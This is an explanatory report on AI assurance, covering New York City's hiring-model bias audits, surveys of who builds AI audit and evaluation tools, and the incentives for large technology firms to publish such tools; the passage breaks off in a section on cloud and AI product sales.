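# Why large technology firms supply so many AI assurance tools, and what that means for governance

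## What AI assurance is and who takes part in it

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets stated criteria. A hospital may want to know whether a diagnostic model is accurate enough to buy, or a city whether a hiring model treats men and women alike. Somebody has to test the model, compare the results with the criteria, and report to people who did not see the tests. AI companies, their customers, governments, universities, accountants and campaign groups all do some of this work. Much of the software for testing AI systems comes from firms that build AI systems, and people in the field disagree about how much of a problem this is for governance.

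The definition follows the UK government's wording. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, an online guide with case studies, lists regulation, standards, ethical guidelines and an organisation's own values as possible sources of the criteria. A system can therefore satisfy its owner's values and still break the law, so the word "assured" means little unless the reader knows which criteria were used.

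The term comes from accountancy, according to the same department's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). The department describes measuring as gathering numerical or descriptive data on how the system functions, and often obtaining documents about its design and management. Evaluating means assessing risks and effects, for instance by comparing the data with a benchmark from a standard or a regulator's guidance. Communicating can range from sharing a dashboard with colleagues to issuing a public certificate.

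### A hiring model, from criterion to report

Under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer may use a model to read job applications and choose whom to interview only if someone independent has audited it for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For each category of sex, race and ethnicity, the auditor calculates the share of applicants the model moved forward, called the selection rate. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the category that did best to get the impact ratio. A group with a ratio of 0.5 was selected half as often as the most successful group.

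In the department's worked example, the employer asks the model's vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an independent auditor its records of past applicants at several employers. The model had selected 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.979. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The gaps are wider when the auditor groups applicants by both sex and race. The model selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for example, a ratio of 0.789. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that small (under 2% of the data), but has to justify the omission and still publish the group's other numbers.

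The employer then posts a summary in the jobs section of its website, giving the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the rates and ratios. The employer has now met a legal condition for using the model, applicants can look up how each group fared, and another employer that has never used the model may rely on the same audit.

But the rule sets no ratio at which a model fails, so nobody has decided whether 0.84 is good enough. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that an effective external audit has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, so that the people who depend on it can act. On that view, New York's audit measures and communicates but leaves most of the evaluation to its readers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that the law's scope appears too narrow to have changed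 employers' behaviour much.

### Three kinds of tool

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a public list of tools for AI assurance called the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. In the catalogue, "tool" means almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy, from program code to staff workshops. An expert group has sorted the entries into technical, procedural and educational tools.

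Technical tools deal with properties of the system such as bias, explainability, performance and security. One example is IBM's AI Fairness 360, a toolkit for measuring bias. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) classes it among the tools for analysing a model's performance. Procedural tools guide an organisation through a process. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has written a template to help healthcare projects think through an algorithm's likely effects before using it. Educational tools, such as the online course on AI assurance from the UK government and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, train people.

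Of these three, only the IBM toolkit works directly on a model. A template can remind an employer to check for bias, but the check itself still requires software, or at least a spreadsheet. The OECD also classes technical documentation, certification and technical standards as technical tools, but the argument about large firms mostly concerns software, benchmarks and datasets that test, explain, monitor or filter an AI system.

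### Who carries out the assessment

Engineers and product inspectors agreed on terms for these roles long before AI, and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, defines them. A first-party assessment is done by the organisation that provides the thing being assessed. The vendor of the hiring model does a first-party assessment when it tests its own model, even if it brings in an outside consultant who works under its control. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as an employer trying out the model before buying it. The standard also counts regulators who protect consumers as second parties, although some people think of regulators as neutral. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

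Writers on AI audits often define these terms differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes audits by the developer's contractors, including the big four accounting firms, as second-party audits, and counts auditors as third parties only if they have no contract with the developer. An auditor whom the developer pays but does not control is therefore a third party under the ISO/IEC definition but a second party under the paper's. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers that let outsiders see non-public information typically do so under individually negotiated contracts. Hardly any assessor with such access would count as a third party under the stricter definition. The ISO/IEC definition is more useful for describing the field as it is, as long as one also considers who pays the assessor.

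A developer knows its system best but has an interest in reporting good results, which is why outside assessors are appealing. Ojewale and colleagues note that audits inside a company can produce false assurance, or "audit washing", where an audit is used to make a system look accountable without real scrutiny. Outsiders may be free of that conflict of interest, but Brundage and colleagues point out that they may see too little to assess the risks.

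AI developers, the companies that deploy their systems and specialist assurance providers can all do assurance work, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The government estimated that the British market had more than 520 companies and about £1 billion of value added in 2024, but described third-party firms as a relatively small part of it. Regulators write and enforce rules, accreditation bodies check that assurance providers are competent, and charities and universities contribute templates, research and public criticism.

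The term "assurance" came from accounting, and accountants are now taking part in AI assurance. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) sets out a process that includes a report template based partly on business accounting. Researchers have tried the process on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, announced a certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology reviews US federal and state proposals, which range from independent organisations that would certify models to assessors who would work inside AI companies.

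### The maker, the user and the judge

"First-party" and "third-party" describe who carries out an assessment, not who wrote the software used in it. Any assurance tool involves three roles: the maker, the user who runs it on a system, and whoever decides whether the result is good enough for the purpose. The OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI* already lists makers and intended users separately in its framework for comparing tools, but people easily overlook the distinction when they argue about independence.

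Under New York's rule, an auditor is not independent if he or she helped to develop, distribute or use the hiring model, or has a job with or a financial interest in its vendor or an employer that uses it. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set no condition on who made the auditor's own software, so an otherwise independent auditor could calculate every ratio with IBM's toolkit and still qualify. IBM would be the tool's maker, the auditor would be its user, and the judge would be whoever reads the summary and decides what to do about a ratio of 0.84.

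Auditors often appear to use software that somebody else designed. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners in which 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, while only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. The survey does not establish how many of those tools came from AI developers.

One organisation can also hold all three roles. A developer is maker, user and judge if it tests its model on its own benchmark and then decides by itself that the model is fit for release. Few people would call that independent. Independence is harder to assess when an outsider runs the test, and perhaps judges the result, but uses a developer's tool. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria themselves, instead of only validating the approaches a company has chosen. If a tool comes with its metrics built in,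 its maker has already made some of the choices that Brundage and colleagues would give to the auditor.

### Standards, and tools that turn into standards

AI systems are easier to assess when people have already agreed on the criteria. A formal standard is a specification that a recognised standards body has adopted, usually after its members reach consensus. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says such standards distinguish assurance from advice. A bias audit, for example, needs agreement on what "bias" means, how to measure it, and how much of it is acceptable. According to the UK government, the British Standards Institution bases the bias measurements in its algorithm-auditing service on a document called ISO/IEC 24027. ISO's *Conformity assessment* page explains that ISO does not issue certificates, so a company that wants one has to go to an outside certification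 body.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law the standard covers, so the people who draft the standard have a good deal of influence over what compliance means in practice.

A de facto standard is a tool, format or test that becomes the norm through use rather than formal adoption. This can happen unintentionally. Programmers copy a free tool on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and mark it as a favourite. The OECD automatically collects only the most popular technical tools from GitHub for its catalogue (the catalogue's description gives the cut-off as the 90th percentile in one place and the 99th in another). ChatGPT, itself a leading developer's product, helps label the entries before a review. Officials and auditors looking for a method then find the popular tools first.

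Something like this has happened with SHAP, a method based on game theory for estimating how much each input, such as years of experience, contributed to a model's output. Ojewale and colleagues found it to be the most popular performance-analysis tool on GitHub in their survey. They also report that official guidance often suggests explainability tools such as SHAP, even though critics argue that its results are easy to misuse. As a result, an auditor who prefers another method probably has to explain why.

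### Which firms count as large

Microsoft, Google and Amazon are large by any measure, but whether a borderline company counts as large depends on the question being studied. Ojewale and colleagues set the threshold at 10,000 employees and find that for-profit firms above it are over-represented among the makers of the most popular performance-analysis tools. Headcount is easy to look up, but it is a poor guide to a company's place in AI. For example, OpenAI had far fewer than 10,000 employees when the researchers collected their data in 2022 and 2023, yet OpenAI Evals, its toolkit for testing language models, is among the most popular AI-specific tools in the same survey.

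Brundage and colleagues define a frontier developer by capability rather than number of employees, as a company that produces general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition includes small laboratories but excludes a cloud company that sells testing software alongside other firms' models. Both kinds of company can supply the tests for a market in which they also sell, so "large technology firm" makes most sense as a name for leading AI developers and cloud companies together. Studies that classify firms by number of employees will miss some of these companies.

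### The question in dispute

In the New York example, it hardly matters who wrote the auditor's software, because the city has fixed the formula and any correct calculation will give 0.979. Much of assurance is less standardized. Someone who writes a test of whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice has to choose the questions, decide what counts as a safe answer and pick a scoring method, and everyone who later runs the test adopts those choices.

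Auditors who use tools from large technology firms may not have to accept them as supplied. If a tool is open source, outsiders can read, check and change its code, and Ojewale and colleagues recommend open licensing partly for that reason. The same researchers heard from auditors who distrust the interfaces through which companies grant access to their systems, because the company decides what to share. A free toolkit that runs on an auditor's own computer may deserve less suspicion than an interface run by the company.

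## Who builds which assurance tools

The most complete count of AI audit tools, by Ojewale and colleagues, ends in September 2023. It lists 390 tools, sorted by the stage of an audit at which people use them, and records what kind of organisation made each one. It defines tools broadly, so a page of ethical principles counts as one tool, as does IBM's AI Fairness 360. Many of the tools people now use on chatbots and AI agents came later, so the survey is most useful as a baseline for the period around the launch of ChatGPT. The evidence for what has happened since is patchier.

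### How the researchers built their list

In August 2022 the researchers compiled an initial list of 148 tools from academic audit studies, news articles, government reports, case files and older lists. They already knew 79 of these tools from their own work. They then searched Google and GitHub in English, focusing on the categories where they had found the fewest tools. They stopped each search after two consecutive pages of 30 results contained no specific tool. They had added 181 tools by October, and they added another 61 over the next year.

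One researcher labelled each tool by its maker (for-profit, non-profit, government or academic), its licence and its intended users, and at least one colleague checked the labels. The team also interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including large technology companies, start-ups, newsrooms, universities and government agencies. The researchers derived the seven stages below by sorting the tools, then fitted the interviews to those stages.

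| Stage of the audit | Purpose of the tools | Count in the paper's text | Count in the paper's table | Share made by for-profit firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Finding systems and harms worth investigating | 43 | 45 | – |
| Standards identification and management | Setting principles, checklists and documentation | 184 | 194 | – (for principle statements alone, 77.2% came from not-for-profit makers) |
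| Transparency infrastructure | Giving auditors controlled access to a company's model or data | 12 | 13 | 75.0% |
| Data collection | Gathering evidence without going through the company's own interface | 42 | 43 | 19.0% |
| Performance analysis | Measuring and explaining a model's behaviour | 116 | 126 | – (large firms over-represented among the most popular tools) |
| Audit communication | Presenting results to a wider audience | 2 | 2 | – |
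| Advocacy | Organising a response to the harm | 13 | 14 | – |

A dash means that the researchers chart the makers without stating a percentage.

The first column of counts adds up to 412 and the second to 437. Both exceed 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages, but the researchers do not explain why the totals differ. The ranking is the same in both columns, with standards and performance analysis together accounting for nearly three quarters of the entries.

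### Firms and everyone else, stage by stage

Companies had built nine of the 12 tools for transparency infrastructure (75%) and about eight of the 42 tools for data collection (19%). These counts are similar, but the percentages differ because non-profits, universities and governments had built about 34 data-collection tools and only three for transparency infrastructure.

This is unsurprising, because transparency infrastructure is mostly interfaces or databases through which a model's operator gives outsiders access, such as Google's AI Test Kitchen, and usually only the operator can build them. The 75% figure is also fragile, since two more tools from universities would have lowered it to 64%.

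Outsiders collect their own data when a company will not release what they need, or when they do not trust what it releases. Mozilla's YouTube Regrets project and Citizen Browser, a tool from the non-profit newsroom The Markup, both rely on users who donate their data. MuckRock helps people file freedom of information requests. Technology firms build data collection tools too, such as Meta's platform for simulating interactions on Facebook. Auditors who collect data from outside a firm face technical and legal problems, which bear heavily on whether they can check the firms at all, a question this report takes up later.

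Ojewale and colleagues also single out non-profits as important makers of tools for harms discovery, such as databases of AI incidents, though they give no percentage. The American Civil Liberties Union of Washington wrote a toolkit to help communities question the algorithms used on them. But companies also sell services for harms discovery. Twitter used HackerOne, a commercial platform that pays people for reporting faults, to let the public look for bias in its image-cropping algorithm.

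In the standards stage, 75 of the entries are statements of principle and similar documents, an especially large number of them written by non-profits and government agencies. Another 41 are checklists and other self-assessments. Only 8% of the tools for this stage include code or data, whereas most tools in every other stage do. Firms also contribute to this stage, as Microsoft did with its AI Fairness Checklist. Companies produce both documents and software, but they account for a smaller share of the documents.

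Performance analysis is the stage most relevant to the argument about large firms. It includes 63 tools for measuring accuracy or safety, 33 for explaining models and 27 for fairness, but only two for qualitative analysis. The finding that firms with more than 10,000 employees are over-represented applies only to the most popular of these tools. Ojewale and colleagues also write that large technology companies built most of the toolkits "currently dominating" the field. Neither statement means that large firms made most of the 116 tools.

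### What the most popular tools have in common

The paper lists the tools that programmers have most often "forked" on GitHub, meaning that they copied the code to use or change it. Scrapy is first, with 10,140 forks, followed by Selenium, Appium and CARLA. The researchers class all four as data collection tools, and none comes from a leading AI developer. But nobody wrote them for AI audits either. Scrapy collects web pages, Selenium and Appium automate browsers and phone apps, and CARLA simulates driving. Together the four have about twice as many forks as all the performance-analysis tools on the list, but most of their forks presumably have nothing to do with auditing.

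The performance-analysis tools make a fairer comparison. There are 16 of them if one treats Error Analysis and the Responsible AI Toolbox, whose figures are identical, as one repository. Matching them to the organisations where they began gives the following picture:

| Origin | Tools on the list | Forks |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, including its subsidiary GitHub | Interpret, CodeSearchNet, Fairlearn, Responsible AI Toolbox | 1,669 |
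| Google | BIG-bench (with many outside contributors), TensorFlow Privacy, Language Interpretability Tool, TensorFlow Model Analysis | 1,563 |
| IBM | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, AI Fairness 360, AI Explainability 360 | 2,067 |
| OpenAI | Evals | 2,242 |
| Universities | SHAP, LIME, Foolbox | 5,173 |
| Start-up | Seldon Core | 780 |

Large technology firms account for 12 of the 16 tools but only about 56% of the forks. Their lead comes from producing many moderately popular toolkits. Two of the three most-forked tools, SHAP (first) and LIME (third), came out of the University of Washington.

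Who built a tool is also only a rough guide to who controls it. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects, hosts all three IBM toolkits in the table. An auditor worried about IBM's influence would need to know who now decides on changes to them, which the survey did not record.

Popularity and openness are less closely linked than this list suggests. Across the whole survey, 77.9% of the tools were free and open source, but 30.1% of performance analysis tools and 42.4% of tools that explain models were proprietary. Some of these products come from companies much smaller than Microsoft. Of the 20 best-funded private organisations in the survey, 14 had a performance analysis tool, including specialists such as Fiddler AI, Arthur and TruEra, none of which had more than 100 employees. Large companies that give toolkits away and start-ups that sell products are therefore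 both prominent at this stage, so a for-profit maker is not necessarily a large one.

### How far to trust the survey

The team searched hardest for the rarer kinds of tool, so the table may understate how far performance-analysis tools outnumber others, such as advocacy tools. The charts of company size rely on Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies, which had employee estimates for 171 of the 312 organisations. The charts leave out tools whose makers have no entry. Volunteer projects and small research groups are probably the most likely to be missing, and if so, the charts exaggerate large firms' role.

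The collection is also overwhelmingly English and Western. The researchers tried translated searches, including on the Chinese search engine Baidu, and found nothing to add. They took this as a sign that their method could not find non-English tools, which seems right. Because the survey includes almost nothing from Chinese companies, it cannot establish who makes assurance tools worldwide.

The figures also contain small inconsistencies. No whole number of documents out of 75 comes to 77.2%, so the researchers probably calculated the share of not-for-profit principle statements from a slightly different total. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives the number of tools surveyed as 435 rather than 390, and *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop abstract, mentions interviews with 35 practitioners and "over 400 tools". The collection may have grown between versions. These inconsistencies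 do not change the broad pattern, but they are a reason not to rely on differences of a few percentage points.

### What other inventories add

RAND's *Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI* (2024), commissioned by the British Embassy in Washington, gives a second count from almost the same period. RAND had eight weeks, from November 2023 to January 2024, to look for British and American tools, and found 233. Of these, 155 are technical, 87 procedural and 19 educational, with some in more than one category.

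Of the 163 American tools, 119 were technical and 49 procedural, while the 66 British tools were split almost evenly, with 37 technical and 38 procedural. The contrast is clearer in the finer categories, where 115 of the 138 software tools and toolkits were American but 13 of the 18 audit processes were British. The large firms in RAND's examples are also nearly all American, so some of the apparent division between companies and governments may be a division between the United States and Britain.

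American universities were involved in 45 of the American tools (about 27%), sometimes together with a firm, as when Microsoft Research worked with the University of Pennsylvania. In Britain, universities were involved in 6 of the 66 tools. RAND gives no equivalent share for large technology firms in its overview of the results, but it reports that companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Google have developed wide-ranging toolkits and appear to update them regularly.

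RAND also found companies outside the technology industry that write procedures. Rolls-Royce made a framework covering 32 aspects of social impact, trust, transparency and governance, first for its own staff and then for the public. Comcast, a telecommunications company, has a set of security and privacy requirements for all its AI applications. These companies are hard to classify as either "technology firms" or "public interest" makers.

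RAND's total is also difficult to interpret because it mixes individual tools with toolkits that contain several. The report includes six IBM toolkits, for fairness, privacy, explainability, uncertainty, documentation and robustness. Each bundles various metrics or methods but counts as one tool, as does a two-page checklist. Counting metrics instead of packages would probably raise the large firms' share of technical tools, though nobody appears to have tried it.

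People keep adding tools to the OECD's catalogue, but its public pages give no totals by maker. The framework behind it has fields for the organisation that developed each tool and for a "stakeholder group", whose options include academia, the private sector, civil society and the public sector. Even totals by stakeholder group would not separate large firms such as Google from small start-ups, because both belong to the private sector.

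Anyone using the OECD catalogue to measure large technology firms' share of assurance tools would first have to remove the entries that aren't assurance tools. The entries added in summer 2026 include a benchmark from Salesforce for customer-service agents and an open-source kit for deciding whether a model is fit for release, both of which are plainly assurance tools. But they also include Amazon's Nova Premier, which is an AI model, and an Amazon system that looks for anomalies in the water use of the company's buildings. Counting those two would inflate the firms' share.

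Ayling and Chapman's academic review, *Putting AI ethics to work* (2021), compares AI ethics tools with older practices such as environmental impact assessment and financial audit. It also compares the tools by the stakeholders they support, the parts of an AI system's life they cover and the techniques they use. Another academic review, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), sorts tools by the role and the stage they serve. This helps someone choosing a tool, but "who" here means the person working on the AI system, not the tool's maker.

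Ayling and Chapman help explain why any inventory looks so mixed. In their account, the years from 2016 to 2019 produced mainly high-level principles. Computer scientists then treated fairness and transparency as engineering problems, and after that came proposals for impact assessments, audits and standards. A list compiled in 2023 includes work from all these phases, so the large number of principle statements in it is weak evidence of what people were still making at the time.

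### Tools for generative models

Generative models changed what assurance tools have to do. AI Fairness 360 suits a model that gives each applicant a yes or a no, because a tester can count the answers for each group. A chatbot produces open-ended text, so the tester has to think up inputs, run them and find a way to grade the replies. Much of this work is "red-teaming", where testers try to make a system misbehave.

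The table compares nine well-known tools, four from companies and five from elsewhere. They are a selection rather than a representative sample, so this split can't be used to estimate what share of all assurance tools come from companies.

| Tool | Maker | What it does | Licence | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Sends hostile prompts to a generative system and scores the replies | Open source (MIT) | Grew out of scripts that Microsoft's own red team used |
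| garak | Nvidia; began as an independent project | Scans a language model for known weaknesses, such as leaking data | Open source (Apache 2.0) | Public project; no count of audits |
| Llama Guard | Meta | A language model that labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe | Meta's own licence, with conditions | Serves as a filter in applications; researchers also use it to grade tests |
| Petri | Anthropic | An AI agent holds long conversations with a model, and another model grades them | Open source (MIT) | Anthropic has tested its own and other developers' models with it |
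| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute, a government body | A framework for writing and running evaluations | Open source (MIT) | Other organisations build on it, including Anthropic for Petri |
| Dioptra | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | A test bed for measuring how attacks affect a model | Open source | Public project; no count of audits |
| AI Verify | AI Verify Foundation, set up by Singapore's government | Combines technical tests with process checks, mainly for conventional predictive models | Open source (Apache 2.0) | Companies have piloted it |
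| Moonshot | AI Verify Foundation | Runs benchmarks and red-teaming on language models | Open source (Apache 2.0) | Companies have piloted it |
| Evaluation harness | EleutherAI, a non-profit research group | Runs language models through a large collection of benchmarks | Open source (MIT) | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used it for a public leaderboard |

Governments now write technical tools, a kind of software that the 2023 survey associated mostly with companies. Inspect and Dioptra clearly qualify, as does most of Moonshot. Among these nine tools, though, the company ones have a different emphasis. Three of the four come with a particular way of attacking or questioning a model, and Llama Guard comes with a particular list of what is unsafe. Inspect and EleutherAI's harness are closer to general frameworks for running tests that users have written themselves or taken from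 others. A public framework can therefore run a company's benchmark, so the choice of framework is weak evidence of who chose the questions.

It is also hard to assign each tool to a single maker, and a count that did so would miss most of the overlap between makers. Petri runs on Inspect, so an outsider who uses Petri relies on a British government framework and on Anthropic's choices about how to probe a model. Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the leading members of the AI Verify Foundation when it started. garak became a large firm's tool when Nvidia took on the existing project.

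Nearly all the tools in the table are open source, whoever made them, so licences do not separate the two sides either. Llama Guard is the exception. Anyone can download and run the model, but Meta's licence attaches conditions that an ordinary open-source licence would not.

The last column of the table has the least information. Developers publish accounts of their own testing, and downloads are easy to count, but neither shows how many independent assessors rely on a tool or how much weight they give to its results. The available evidence shows that firms make several prominent tools for generative models and that public bodies have built serious alternatives, but it is not enough to determine who leads.

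### Who publishes the evaluations

Making a tool and using it are separate roles, and there is better recent evidence on use. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers report about their foundation models with what others report. Foundation models are general-purpose models not yet fitted to a particular application. The study uses 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, all collected between July and October 2025. Of the later sources, 211 came wholly from third parties and 17 wholly from developers. In the other 20, a developer reported results for its own model and other companies' models.

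The researchers then scored the sources on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A source got 0 for a topic it did not mention, 1 for a vague remark, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context.

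First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. The gap remained in all seven topics after the researchers adjusted for differences such as year and type of organisation. Among the 16 developers the researchers show separately, Google had the highest average, 1.30, followed by Meta with 1.18. OpenAI scored 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and the French company Mistral 0.32. The largest firms in that group told the public more than most of their smaller competitors did, but still much less than outside evaluators typically do on the topics those evaluators choose.

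Reporting has also got worse in some areas. Developers gave noticeably less detail on environmental impact after the third quarter of 2023, and reporting on bias declined similarly. Meta's earlier models came with substantial evaluations of bias, but its most recent release in the data mentioned bias only vaguely. Only about 8% of first-party reports covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators. In ten interviews, developers' staff and others in the field gave explanations ranging from a lack of good methods to worry about the company's image.

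The study's design probably widens the gap. The researchers found third-party work by searching for each topic, so an outside paper on bias is included because it evaluates bias, and it does not seem to be marked down for leaving out carbon emissions. A developer's report, by contrast, gets a zero for every topic it leaves out. The researchers also kept only peer-reviewed papers from their literature search, which removes some of the weaker outside work. The developers' score of 0.77 therefore reflects both how much they cover and how well they explain it, while the third-party score of 2.64 mostly reflects how well outsiders explain what they chose to study.

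The averages also measure only detail, and Reuel and colleagues did not judge whether the evaluations were sound. They excluded joint testing with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit evaluator, because it dealt with other dangers, such as biological weapons. The results should not be applied to those dangers, which outsiders often need a developer's cooperation to test for. Their definition of "third-party" is also broader than usual in the field, since it includes a developer's evaluation of a competitor's model.

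Even on a cautious reading of the evidence, outsiders publish a great deal of detailed work on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, while developers often publish little. Firms can still lead in making tools, because outsiders may produce most of the published findings on a topic using measures that a developer designed. The study recorded who reported an evaluation but not who wrote the test, so it would count a university team that ran a Google benchmark as a third party.

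Reuel and colleagues point out that only developers can authoritatively report where their data came from, how much computing power they used and whom they hired to label data. Better tools would not supply these facts to an outsider who lacks them.

### What the market figures measure

The UK government estimates that the British assurance market had 524 companies and £1.01 billion of value added in 2024. These figures can indicate the market's scale, but they do not show who makes the tools. The 524 companies can include developers with an assurance product as well as independent auditors, and third-party firms are only a small part of the total.

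Revenue is a particularly poor measure of the influence of free software. If an accounting firm charges a client for an audit and does the calculations with IBM's free toolkit, AI Fairness 360, the fee counts towards the accounting firm's output and IBM earns nothing from it directly. The statistics don't record the toolkit's role, even though it may have shaped the whole audit. Independent firms' assurance revenue could therefore grow quickly while they also became more dependent on large firms' software.

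Supplier directories have a similar gap. The *AI Governance Vendor Report* from IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, covers only companies that offer comprehensive governance services, so it leaves out vendors of single-purpose tools for evaluating models, which are the products most relevant here.

### Where the imbalance holds

In 2023, large technology firms were heavily over-represented among the makers of popular software for analysing a model's performance. Companies also made most of the few tools that give auditors controlled access to a system. For generative models, large technology firms clearly remain prominent, but their share is unknown. The evidence does not support the broader claim that they supply most AI assurance tools.

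Organisations other than large technology firms, however, made roughly four fifths of the surveyed tools for stating principles and for collecting data from outside. They also produce most published evaluations of social impact, but that finding concerns who reports results, not who builds tools. They probably supply most incident databases too, although the published percentages are not enough to confirm this.

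Nobody seems to have measured who makes the tools used in actual audits, weighted by how much each audit relied on them. This would be hard, partly because much of the software never becomes public. Several of the practitioners whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed preferred to build their own tools. One government auditor said that existing tools would only complicate the work. Another reason, given by a university-based auditor, was that people who control the infrastructure for testing an algorithm have power, because nobody in the organisation can ask someone else. Public catalogues miss these home-made tools, whether they belong to a city government or to the internal testing team of a large AI developer.

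## Why large firms supply so many technical tools

A firm that publishes an assurance tool needs the means to build it and a reason to give it away. Large firms are usually said to have the means because they have access to models and usage data, have computing power and engineers, and have often already built the tool for their own staff. The usual reasons suggested for giving it away are that a free tool can help sell cloud and AI products, impress customers and recruits, or influence future rules. Outsiders can check most of the claims about means but usually have to infer the reasons, although IBM gave some of its own when it released AI Fairness 360.

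### Access to models and usage data

A developer can examine the inside of its own model and see how customers use it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what only the companies hold: logs of users' conversations, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal test results. Some tools are useless without such data. Anthropic's Clio, for example, analyses people's conversations with the company's chatbot for patterns while protecting their privacy. An outsider could write similar software but would have no comparable conversations to run it on. According to the paper, even Clio covered only users of Anthropic's own app, not businesses that connect to the model through a programming interface.

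Access to private data and closed models doesn't fully explain why large firms supply so many technical tools. If it were the main reason, they would lead where a tool needs that access and have no particular advantage elsewhere. The 2023 survey by Ojewale's team fits the first part of that prediction, since companies had made most of the transparency infrastructure. But large firms are also prominent among the makers of toolkits like AI Fairness 360, which needs little more than a table of a model's decisions and the applicants' groups, and an employer can give that table to an auditor.

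### Computing power and engineers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft spent a combined €672 billion on land, buildings and equipment from 2015 to 2024, according to *The real winners of the AI Race* by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies. SOMO examined 12 valuable generative AI start-ups and found that ten relied on those three firms for the infrastructure to train and run their models. Only one model in its sample, Hugging Face's Bloom, was trained on a public supercomputer.

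How much computing power matters depends on the tool. AI Fairness 360 can run on an ordinary laptop. Anthropic's Petri depends on long conversations between models, and its makers had to repeat these many times to find out whether the grades made sense. Computing power should therefore give large firms a bigger advantage in tools for generative models than in the older toolkits. But the lead that researchers have documented is in the older toolkits, and the cost of computing can't explain much of it.

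Engineers are a more likely explanation, because both kinds of tool need them. Someone has to turn a method from an academic paper into software that other people can install, write the instructions and fix what breaks. By 2020, AI Fairness 360 offered about 70 metrics and 11 algorithms for reducing bias, according to IBM employees Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic. A doctoral student might have invented any one of those algorithms, but would have had little career reason to maintain all 11.

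Firms can also hire the people who might otherwise have built tools elsewhere. *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (Ahmed and Jia, 2024) gives the example of Carnegie Mellon University, which lost 50 AI scientists to Uber in 2015. Still, SHAP and LIME both came out of a university, so a small team can evidently produce a very popular tool, though producing and maintaining a whole range of them is harder.

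### Tools that firms have already built

Developers have to test their models even if no one outside the company sees the results. Once they have built the testing software, publishing it costs comparatively little. Microsoft, for example, published PyRIT, which grew out of its red team's own scripts.

In an invented example, a firm has already spent £2 million (C) building a tool. Preparing it for release (cleaning up the code, writing instructions, getting legal approval) would cost £150,000 (R), and three years of upkeep would cost £600,000 (U). The firm expects publishing to bring benefits worth £1 million (B) through extra sales, easier recruitment and free improvements from outsiders. It gains by publishing when B > R + U, and here it would gain £250,000. C doesn't affect the decision because the firm has spent that money whether or not it publishes. A non-profit that starts from nothing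 would have to raise C + R + U, or £2.75 million.

| Invented case | Costs that count | Benefit or grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm already has the tool | £750,000 | £1 million | Publishes |
| Firm would have to build the tool just to publish it | £2.75 million | £1 million | Does not build it |
| Firm has the tool, but expects to lose £400,000 when outsiders use it to find faults in its products | £1.15 million | £1 million | Keeps it private |
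| Non-profit starts from nothing | £2.75 million | £1 million | Cannot afford it |
| Non-profit adapts the firm's free tool for £200,000 | £950,000 | £1 million | Can afford it, but inherits the firm's design |

With these numbers, the firm releases only what it needed anyway and withholds a tool that would embarrass it. The cheapest way for the non-profit to take part is to build on the firm's work. This can happen even if no one at the firm has a strategy for controlling assurance.

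The example also suggests why a firm's size matters. Release and upkeep cost about the same however many customers a firm has, but the benefit probably grows with the number of customers. If publishing made each customer worth an extra £100, the firm would need more than 7,500 customers for it to pay off. A start-up with 200 customers may have an equally good internal tool but no reason to release it.

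### Sales of cloud and AI products

A free tool can raise demand for something its maker sells. A bank that worries about discrimination lawsuits may put off buying a lending model, and a toolkit for checking the model removes one reason to wait.

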